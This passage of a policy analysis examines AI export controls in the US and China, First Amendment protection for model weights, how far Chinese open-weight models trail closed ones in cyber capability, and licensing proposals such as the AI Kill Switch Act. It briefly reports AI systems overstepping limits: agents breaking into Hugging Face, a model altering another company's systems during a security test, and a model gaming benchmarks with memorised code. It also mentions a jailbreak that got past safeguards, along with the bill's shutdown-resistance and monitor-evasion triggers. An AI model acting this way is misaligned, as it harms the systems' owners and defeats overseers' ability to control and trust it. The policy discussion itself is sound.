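The panel's opinion is no longer law, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it in September 1999 when it agreed to rehear the appeal before a larger group of judges. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and a judge dismissed what remained of the case in 2003. The district court's rulings still stand, but other courts don't have to follow them.

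Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export the relevant chapter of his textbook on paper but needed a licence to export it electronically. In April 2000 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it held that a court must consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. The court did not decide whether the export rules met that test, and sent the case back because the rules had changed.

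*Junger* remains binding precedent in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. The surviving appellate law on export controls therefore treats source code as speech but allows the government to regulate it for what it does. No appellate ruling still in force holds that licensing the export of code is unconstitutional. Neither case involved anything like a trained model.

### The American control on closed weights

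The Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also added the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations to the department's list of controlled items, under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, traces that threshold to a 2023 Biden executive order. Exporting such weights to nearly any country would have required a licence, with an exception for companies from a short list of allied countries if the companies met security conditions.

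The rule excluded published weights. American export regulations generally do not cover technology that its owner has made public, though the encryption rules of the 1990s had been an exception. The department also meant to exempt closed models less powerful than the best open one, since a foreign buyer who could not get a closed model could download the open one instead. At the time, the largest open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had been trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well below the 10²⁶ threshold.

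The entry did not cover hosted access either, because a user who sends questions to a model in Virginia does not receive its weights. In its letter to Anthropic seventeen months later, the department required a licence for such access, but it relied on other parts of export law.

The control on weights never took effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the department announced that it was rescinding the framework and would not enforce it. The Trump administration objected to the burden on American companies and to the ranking of friendly countries into tiers, and its complaints were mainly about chips.

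The withdrawal therefore provides no evidence on whether a control on weights can work. On paper, the entry avoided the main weakness of the encryption rules because it applied only to material that was still secret. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a closed model has its own reasons to protect the weights, so officials and companies would mostly have wanted the same thing. But a licence requirement does not stop a thief, and stolen weights, once published, are as easy to copy as PGP was.

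### China's draft catalogue

Since 2001, China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. It added algorithms in 2020 after the first Trump administration threatened to ban the Chinese-owned app TikTok, according to *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed a much larger addition of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, in Announcement 48, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026).

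The draft would prohibit the export of six AI technologies and require a licence for 17. The prohibited technologies include tools that generate malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure. Those that would need a licence range from AI-assisted discovery of software flaws to translation between Chinese and the country's minority languages. The most important entry for developers of large models is "core technology", which covers a model's weights, main training checkpoints, source code, architecture, and methods for training and running it efficiently.

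#### How the tests combine

A model's core technology would need an export licence if the model meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the top ten in the world on certain measures at the time of export

A model that a company trains on "important data" and offers as a service would also be restricted, whatever its size, and one trained on "core data", a more sensitive category, would fall under an outright ban. China's cyberspace regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety.

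The Bloomberg report instead describes a control on models that are trained on important data *and* have at least 2 trillion parameters. On that reading, a huge model trained only on ordinary web text would not be controlled. Two law-firm analyses, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) and JT&N's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), list the data and model size as separate grounds for control. ChinaTalk also treats the three technical thresholds as alternatives, and that reading is better supported than Bloomberg's.

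According to JT&N, the ground based on important data has two exceptions. One is for data that anyone can lawfully obtain from public sources. The other applies when important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the data the developer used. For this second exception, the important data must not have substantially improved the model's ability to develop core technology in the field concerned, the developer must have taken security measures, and the model must not reproduce the data in its answers. If officials measured the share in tokens, a model trained on 60 trillion tokens could include up to 60 billion tokens of important data. A model that qualifies for either exception could still need a licence under the three technical tests.

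The compute test currently catches no Chinese models. ChinaTalk, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts the largest Chinese training runs at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four Chinese models exceed the parameter limit, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. Chinese developers are short of computing power, and many of them build "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of their parameters for each token and so need relatively few operations for their size. Parameter count is therefore a better indicator of who is at the Chinese frontier, but developers can easily evade the limit by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters.

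The ranking test is the hardest to apply. The draft refers to evaluations by "mainstream" testing organisations and large industrial platforms, in China and abroad, but does not name any. The measures include overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide usage, safety and training efficiency. ChinaTalk points out that rankings often disagree and that a high place on one narrow list might be enough to require a licence. A company could also sign a contract in March for a model ranked twelfth, then need a licence to deliver it in June because it has risen to ninth. However, the test does not go out of date as a fixed number of operations does, because there will always be ten models at the top.

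#### Hosted and open models

On the day of the announcement, the Ministry of Commerce published answers to questions, which the technology news site IT之家 reprinted in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The ministry said that whether something counts as an export depends on whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Foreign customers could therefore use a restricted model through an API, an app, a website or an online software service without any export. The ministry also exempted "lightweight" versions that run on a user's own device, but did not define them. JT&N advises companies not to assume that a product qualifies just because its name includes "lightweight".

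Installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export, even if the Chinese developer owns the servers and never gives the customer access to the weights. In that case the developer could get an automatic licence, which the ministry says it would issue more or less on filing. The exemption for hosted access mentions only restricted models and does not specify how the ban on exporting models trained on core data would apply when a foreigner queries one through an API.

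The draft exempts technology that is already public through an open release or an academic paper, so Kimi K3's published weights would stay free to download. The first release of a restricted model's weights still counts as an export, but the ministry promises an automatic licence for it. *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, published in the state-run Global Times, reports that such exports could proceed upon registration.

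Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, was less sure of the practical effect. He said the new requirements could delay or prevent Chinese companies from putting their best open models on global cloud services, according to Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. His doubt is reasonable, because if release requires a licence, even one issued automatically, the government can later stop issuing it. ChinaTalk notes that, more immediately, developers have a reason to publish large models before the final rules arrive.

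The ministry justified the AI controls by saying that criminals or other non-state actors might get tools for attacking critical systems. That reason fits the ban on malicious-code generators but fits the 2 trillion parameter threshold poorly, because parameter count does not measure a model's ability to attack a power grid, and the ministry promises to approve the public release of models that large. ChinaTalk more convincingly classes the entries on large models and chip design as mainly protecting intellectual property. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, they are no longer a trade secret, but the training methods may still be one, and the draft covers those too.

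#### Registration since October

Although the list was still a draft, anyone exporting a technology on it has had to register with China's Ministry of Commerce first since 16 October. This includes transfers that were already under way. The requirement covers selling the technology to a foreign owner, licensing it for use abroad, bringing its Chinese owner under foreign control, and any other situation the ministry specifies. The exporter must state the recipient, country, purpose and price. The ministry leaves companies to judge whether they are covered.

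The provision on foreign control has a precedent in Meta's deal to buy Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents that had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to the deal in December 2025, and Chinese authorities later had it reversed after a security review. ChinaTalk expects that a similar sale would need an export licence under the final catalogue, even if the company moved abroad first.

On 22 October, a social media account of China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. If so, registration delayed those releases by less than a week. The registrations also suggest that companies are reading the list cautiously. By ChinaTalk's count a few days earlier, no DeepSeek model had crossed the compute or parameter threshold, so the company may have registered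 because of a ranking or some other entry, or simply to be safe.

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November, and the ministries can change any of the proposed tests in the final version. Licence requirements apply only once the revised catalogue takes effect, and registration lasts until then, so the consultation first produced a register of who exports what. ChinaTalk finds no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with such a register, and thinks Beijing wants the data to decide what to license.

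### One model under both sets of rules

Imagine a model with 2.5 trillion parameters, of which it uses 300 billion for each token, and a training text of 60 trillion tokens. Only the parameters in use enter the compute sum:

6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (6 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶

The result is just over the compute threshold in both countries, and the model also exceeds China's parameter limit. Suppose its developer used no important data, no open model is more powerful, and a hospital group in Brazil wants to use the model. The table shows what the developer would need if it were American and the Diffusion Rule had stayed in force, and what it would need if it were Chinese and the October draft had become final.

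| How the hospital gets the model | US Diffusion Rule (withdrawn) | China's October draft |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sends it the closed weights | Licence | Licence |
| It uses the model through an API, on servers in the developer's country | Nothing | Nothing |
| It uses the model on the developer's own servers in Brazil | Licence, unless an exception applied | Licence, possibly automatic |
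| It downloads weights that the developer is publishing for the first time | Nothing | Licence, automatic |
| It downloads weights that are already public | Nothing | Nothing |

If the model uses only 120 billion of its parameters for each token, its training compute falls to about 4.3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the American rule no longer applies to it in any form. The Chinese draft still covers it because it has 2.5 trillion parameters in total. If the developer also cuts that total to 1.9 trillion, the draft covers the model only while some ranking places it in the top ten.

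Both countries regulate the private transfer of closed weights most strictly. In a private transfer, the developer knows who the customer is, can write conditions into a contract, and can sue if the customer passes the weights on. Publication irrevocably gives the same weights to everyone, and neither government would have examined it closely. These rules are backwards for preventing misuse. They make more sense for protecting a technological lead, because an owner who publishes has already decided to share the advantage.

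Hosted access is uncontrolled in both columns. This is convenient for developers, but it allows a competitor abroad to distil a hosted model without the weights being exported. The June letter to Anthropic went to the other extreme by requiring a licence for each foreign user.

### Whether the First Amendment protects weights

To restrict published model weights, the US government would need more than a new entry in the export control list. It would be forbidding people to publish, and they would sue under the First Amendment.

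Mark and Scher, who favour restrictions on dangerous models, expect courts to protect the algorithms used to train and run a model, but not its weights. Engineers write those algorithms in a readable programming language, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses. Weights, they argue, are instructions to a machine, and nobody uses trillions of parameters to communicate with a colleague. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose architecture may express an idea but whose lift shafts and foundations are only functional. They also think courts would protect much of the text people generate with a model, as the user's amplified speech.

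Mark and Scher acknowledge that critics may refuse to separate a language model's function from its expression, because its function is to produce expression. Critics can cite some case law. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit said that a novel written in ones and zeros would have the same protection as one written in English, so most people's inability to read weights cannot be decisive. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about pharmacy records, the Supreme Court treated creating and distributing information as speech. The First Amendment also protects people who want to receive information. Mark and Scher stress that nobody discusses a model parameter by parameter, but nobody discusses a photograph pixel by pixel either, and a researcher who downloads a model to study how it works has a better claim to this protection than they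 allow.

The comparison with photographs only partly supports the critics' case, because people look at photographs, whereas nearly everyone who downloads weights does so to run them. In *Corley*, the court accepted that code can be speech but still upheld an order forbidding a website to post a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. A court could well treat weights the same way, accepting that they are speech to some small degree but allowing the government to regulate them for what they do.

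The government would then have to justify the restriction, probably under the test described in *Junger*. It must have a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and it must show that the harm is real and that its rule would actually reduce it. If an American developer wants to publish a model and people can already download an equally dangerous one from a Chinese company, the government will struggle to show that its ban reduces the harm. It would have a much stronger case for restricting the first model to reach some dangerous capability. Anthropic made the same comparison about the Fable 5 jailbreak.

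Whether a restriction would survive in court also depends on its form. Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds of prior restraint. A "classic" one forbids particular speech outright, and they put a scheme for classifying AI research in this category. The government could defend such a scheme only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety, a standard that dates from its failed attempt to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers in 1971. An "administrative" prior restraint makes people apply for permission under a general procedure. Mark and Scher put limits on open releases and on API access in this category, and think courts would probably uphold them even if models count as speech.

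Their optimism depends on the procedure's safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide within a short, fixed period and to go to court to defend any refusal, and required the court to rule promptly. The encryption rules had none of these safeguards, which is largely why the *Bernstein* panel ruled against them. Current export law is not much better, since the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of the Commerce Department's decisions from the ordinary statute on judicial review of agencies. Mark and Scher also think that Congress would have to pass a new law before any agency could require approval for releases, and it could write the deadlines and the right of appeal into that law. If officials instead used a private letter, like the one Anthropic received, to try to stop a developer from publishing weights, the developer could make much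 the same complaints as Bernstein.

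## Chinese open-weight models and attempts to limit their use

Export rules cover models that leave a country, but by 2026 most of the strongest models that anyone could download came from Chinese developers. Critics conclude that national limits on access must fail, because an attacker who cannot use a restricted American model will download a comparable Chinese one. This argument's strength depends on how long the attacker has to wait for a comparable Chinese model and what governments can do to limit its use after release.

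### How far open models lag behind

Epoch AI estimates that the best open models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Its researchers use an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day, they took the best open model available and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because they counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of resamples of the benchmark results. If they had required the open model to have the higher score, the lag would have been six months.

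The estimated gap between open and closed models can depend on whether the comparison allows for margins of error. Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, scored 153.5. On the outright scores, Kimi was at least five months behind when it was released. But its margin of error runs from about 148 to 159, so under the lenient test it may count as level with Gemini 3 Pro or even with later closed models.

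Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger than its estimate. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. Developers of closed models hold back some of their best models, which the index misses because it can include only models with enough public results.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested only cyberattack skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. It gave two Chinese models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older. The institute also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a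 32-step task that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far on this task as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The institute therefore estimates that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

The open models were also cheaper. A full run on the simulated network cost roughly $85 with either Claude model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly overstated their lag. It considers the network result weaker evidence than the short-task results because it had fewer networks to test on, and none had defenders watching for intruders.

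CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, also found that GLM-5.2 performed similarly to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. It judged the model's overall capability to be level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Z.ai released a successor, GLM-5.3, in August. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry finds that GLM-5.3 scores as high on Epoch AI's index of cyber capability as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier.

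These estimates differ in method and subject, but all fall between four and seven months. The critics are right that comparable models become available, though not immediately.

### How much time a restriction buys

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, and gave it only to selected partners. If open models catch up with it after four to seven months, as the UK institute's range suggests, the restriction stops being useful between

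7 April + 4 months = 7 August 2026

and

7 April + 7 months = 7 November 2026

Attackers can remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded, so what counts is the day on which a developer publishes matching weights.

The first was Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot had scheduled for release by 27 July, 111 days after the Mythos announcement. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports its results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average, so the restriction still had some value in late July.

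GLM-5.3 came closer to matching Mythos Preview. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and said it would hold the weights back for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). Anthropic then ran both models on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, 2026). Anthropic's own account, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), concludes that openly available models with such abilities "have now arrived". By this comparison, if the weights appeared on schedule on 28 August, the restriction delayed open access to these abilities by 143 days, or about 4.7 months, which is within the predicted range.

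Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning people about a cheap rival, and other evidence is less clear. If Barry's figure of a six-to-seven-month lag is counted back from late August, GLM-5.3 matches the closed models of late January and February, which came before Mythos Preview. In that case, no open model had yet matched Mythos Preview, and the restriction was still providing extra time.

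The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, the firm's strongest result for an open model. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) adds that in a separate Irregular test of finding flaws planted in open-source code, the model relied on memorized code in roughly 80% of the successful runs examined. Irregular has seen closed models do this too. A good score on well-known software may therefore overstate how well a model, open or closed, would find flaws in unfamiliar code.

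However, an attacker may not need to work with unfamiliar code. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits after the fixes were public but before users received them. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This makes GLM-5.3 capable enough to be dangerous, even if it does not match Mythos Preview.

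The calculation assumes, among other things, that the average lag applies to an unusually capable model. The UK institute warned that its result does not predict whether developers of open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. If large jumps are harder to copy, the restriction gains more time than the average lag suggests.

Another assumption is that no competitor offers the same capability sooner. GPT-5.5 became available through OpenAI's API on 23 April, 16 days after the Mythos announcement. Epoch AI judges that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. If the two had been equally good at this, Anthropic's caution would have delayed attackers who could get past OpenAI's safeguards by about two weeks.

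Restricting a model also probably slows competitors, because they cannot distil a model they cannot query, and the calculation leaves this out. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Graphistry suspected GLM-5.2 was distilled from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. This is unproven, and Z.ai did not comment. If such copying is common, lags measured against models that anyone could query understate how long competitors would take to catch up with a restricted one.

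Companies can also lengthen the lag for hosted models. Anthropic said in October 2026 that it had cut the reasoning text distillers can extract from its models by 90 to 99% and had banned tens of thousands of accounts. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) notes that Anthropic asked other American providers to adopt similar defences, since distillers could otherwise move to a less protected service.

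Finally, access to new open-weight models depends on developers continuing to release them. China's proposed export licences could slow the release of its largest models, and open-weight models would then fall further behind the most advanced models for reasons unrelated to US policy.

A lag of a few months is enough for some purposes. Anthropic says partners with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, though each flaw can still be exploited until someone fixes it and users install the fix. A lag of that length does not help a government that wants to keep a capability from its enemies permanently. The lag hardly mattered for Fable 5, because the model was offline for less than three weeks.

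### American companies that use Chinese models

Restrictions on American models do not settle what to do about Chinese ones, which American businesses have adopted because they are cheap and perform well enough. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report from autumn 2026, names several of these businesses. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. DoorDash sends some tasks in an internal system to Kimi. A US government website also used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

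Nobody has published a full count of the American firms that use Chinese models. In October, the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can access many models, were all Chinese. But OpenRouter has customers in many countries, and its data exclude companies that run downloaded models on their own servers. Its ranking therefore shows high demand for Chinese models, but not the share of American firms that use them.

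The examples also involve different kinds of dependence. A company that sends its customers' messages to a service in China has to trust the provider with the data and could lose access at any time. A company that runs the same model on rented American servers avoids both problems, but it may still worry about flaws or political bias in the model's answers and about whether the developer will release a successor.

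### What governments did about DeepSeek in 2025

Governments first faced this distinction in January 2025, when the chat app from the Chinese developer DeepSeek became one of the most downloaded in the world. Most acted against the app, mainly because it stored users' conversations on servers in China.

Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and on what legal basis. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

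In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app on 15 February, on the privacy regulator's advice. Existing users could keep using the app, and the website stayed open, so the regulator advised them not to enter personal information. The regulator later found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including what they typed, to companies abroad without the users' consent. Downloads resumed in late April, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy. The suspension was easy to get around, but it served its purpose because DeepSeek changed its practices to win back Korean customers.

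Australia, Taiwan, Texas and others barred DeepSeek from government devices. These bans are the easiest to enforce because the government manages the devices and can remove the app, but they don't affect what civil servants do on their own phones.

To block the whole hosted service, a government would also have to order internet providers to cut off the website and the API. Individuals could get around the block with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, but few businesses would build a product on a connection that the law forbids and that might fail at any time.

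None of these measures affects the downloaded model weights. Within two weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, Microsoft and Amazon were offering it on their cloud services, where DeepSeek never saw the customers' data. In May, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a Senate committee that his company did not let its employees use DeepSeek's app. Microsoft could consistently ban the app and offer the model, because one of Smith's objections was that data would be stored in China, and a model running on Microsoft's machines sends nothing there. Regulators mostly wanted to protect personal data and never tried to stop anyone from running the weights, so the app bans of 2025 are weak evidence that national limits fail.

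### American options in 2026

In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused China of stealing American laboratories' intellectual property on an industrial scale. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration could sanction Chinese developers found guilty of theft through distillation. Officials and legislators have since considered at least four measures.

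The Commerce Department can put a foreign company on its Entity List, so that others need a licence to send it American goods or technology. As of mid-October 2026, according to Zhou, the department had not listed any company in response to the distillation complaints. It had already listed Z.ai, then better known as Zhipu, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Z.ai later published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which Americans could download. A listing makes it harder for a company to buy American chips, which may delay its next model, but it does not affect the use of models the company has already published.

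**Procurement bans.** The China FIREWALL Act, which two House members introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from buying or using AI models from "foreign entities of concern". It also covers software built on such models, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Section 1651 of the Senate's proposed defence bill would apply to the Department of Defense and names ten companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu. It extends to "derivative models", meaning those substantially derived from a restricted model through fine-tuning, distillation, merging or compression. Neither measure was law when Zhou described them.

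The derivative rule is necessary because a vendor could otherwise fine-tune Kimi slightly and sell it under an American name, but it is the hardest part to enforce. If a vendor hands over its weights, an inspector can usually recognise a fine-tuned copy by comparing them with the original. Distillation copies a model's behaviour but produces different weights, so the inspector would have to rely on training records or similarities between the two models' answers.

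The indirect effect may be larger than the direct one. A software company with some federal customers would have to maintain two versions of its product or drop the Chinese model, and Zhou expects some firms to cut back on using Chinese models.

The State Department has led an effort to warn foreign governments about distillation. The Republican chairmen of two House committees have opened an investigation and written to Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash about their use of Chinese models. The letters do not oblige the companies to change suppliers, but they make the choice a political problem.

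**Compulsory disclosure.** The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed requiring companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Three unnamed people told Reuters that the aim was to discourage reliance on the technology without new restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support or would become a formal rule. Disclosure would provide the missing count of users, but it would not distinguish companies that send data to China from those that run Qwen on their own servers unless companies also had to state which they do.

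None of these measures would do much to stop attackers, because criminals don't sell to the Pentagon or disclose their suppliers. The measures are better suited to protecting government systems and reducing American dependence on Chinese developers. Those aims are hardly affected by the fact that anyone abroad can still download the weights.

### Monitoring open models or banning them

The US government had already considered restricting open weights two years earlier. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published a report on open models that President Biden had requested in his 2023 order on AI. The NTIA advised against restrictions for the time being. It examined the marginal risk of open weights, meaning the risk they add to what already exists from closed models and other technology, and found too little evidence either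 to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against agreed thresholds, and act if the risks crossed them, possibly by limiting access to weights.

Government testers now have much of the evidence on cyber capability that the NTIA lacked. The leading developers of open models have also changed. A week before the NTIA report, Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, then among the strongest open models in the world, so an American restriction could have prevented some of the most capable releases. In 2026 the same restriction would stop Meta and other American developers but not Chinese developers such as Z.ai and Moonshot. The US government can only try to limit the distribution and use of Chinese models.

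MacCarthy argues that the government should subject open and closed models to the same review and outlaw those that fail. He objects that the administration's voluntary review of frontier models apparently leaves out open ones. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a security test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in reviewing the first model but exempting the second because anyone can download it.

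He says such a ban would work through repositories and cloud companies, and would push a dangerous model into the same underground market as stolen credit cards, which ordinary companies do not use. He points out that governments outlaw guns and child abuse images even though some people break those laws. The images are the closer comparison, because they are also files that people can copy for free. Laws against them reduce their circulation but do not end it.

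The argument is convincing for ordinary businesses. Airbnb and DoorDash have lawyers, auditors and contracts with cloud companies, so they would quickly stop using a banned model. Most small firms would stop too, if only because Hugging Face no longer offered it. The claim that a ban on open weights is unenforceable is therefore too broad.

The case for a ban is less convincing when applied to attackers. Kumari describes a test in which Anthropic gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome, and the model combined them into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of computing, and it cost $20.40 at Zhipu's own API prices. An attacker outside the United States could buy the same service from Zhipu without using an American repository or cloud. A ban would stop some unskilled people inside the country,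 but it would also take the model away from American defenders. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can use its abilities to secure their own systems.

To deal with foreign attackers, MacCarthy proposes cooperating with China on a few narrow dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. He thinks Washington would have more influence in those talks if every model, open or closed, had to pass an American review before anyone could offer it in the United States. That is plausible for developers that sell hosted access to American customers. Washington would have less leverage over a developer that mainly gives its weights away, because it loses no sales when Americans stop downloading them.

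## Proposals to license AI developers

The review MacCarthy wants is a form of licensing, which bars a company from developing or releasing a model until the government approves it. American politicians and researchers have proposed such rules since 2023, but Congress had not passed one by early December 2026. In September, six technology executives signed an accord with President Trump that WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* describes as largely voluntary.

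### The proposals of 2023

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was one of the first people to ask for licences, which his own company would need. In May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI supported licensing requirements based on risk assessments before deployment, and he suggested a new agency that could grant and revoke licences for highly capable models. Jason Matheny, who led the research organisation RAND, also told the Senate that the United States needed a licensing regime, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a study of how government approval of frontier models might work.

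In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) considered requiring licences to deploy a model widely and to develop one. A deployment licence resembles the rules in other high-risk industries, but it may come too late, because someone could steal or leak a dangerous model before its developer applies to release it. The researchers therefore thought a development licence might be a useful addition. They reserved licensing for cases where evidence links a system to large-scale harm and other rules seem unable to control it, and they did not want to license the models of 2023.

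In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a short framework under which an independent body would license AI developers. It covered sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. According to *Certified Safe*, applicants would need programmes for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents, and the regulator could audit them. The senators left for later drafting when a licence could be withdrawn and how a developer could appeal, and the framework never became law. By 2026 even companies well behind the frontier could train a better model than GPT-4, so a regulator that still used it as the benchmark would have had many more developers to license.

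By the spring of 2026, people in Washington were discussing an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves new medicines. Trump's June order disclaimed mandatory licensing, which the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights reads as a rejection of that idea. The first House bill after the order proposed a narrower power.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test. Under the bill, developers could release models without permission, but the government could order a model taken out of use after something went wrong.

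The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to a company if its model required computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, and if the company offers the model to others through an API or a hosted service and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The company would have to keep the technical ability to stop the model from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut it down completely. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out any order itself, without the government having direct control of a switch.

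Four kinds of incident would allow the government to issue one:

- the model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- conduct that its developer or operator did not intend kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss of control

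Only the second requires harm. The fourth is close to a legal definition of misalignment, measured against the intentions of the model's developer or operator. The bill does not settle whose intentions count when the two disagree, for example when a hospital wants a model to do something its developer has forbidden.

The secretary of homeland security would decide, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate, so it could slow a model down or disable one capability instead of shutting everything off. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition the federal appeals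 court in Washington, DC, within 60 days of the order.

Anthropic had none of these deadlines when it received its letter in June. Lieu cites that episode in support of his bill, arguing that the government had to improvise with a trade instrument and had no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. Yet the bill probably would not have authorised an order against Fable 5. Researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards, but the model had not resisted a shutdown, hidden from a monitor or adopted a goal of its own, and nobody had reported deaths or damage. The bill mainly covers models that act against their makers' wishes. When people misuse a model, the government would usually have to wait for serious harm before acting.

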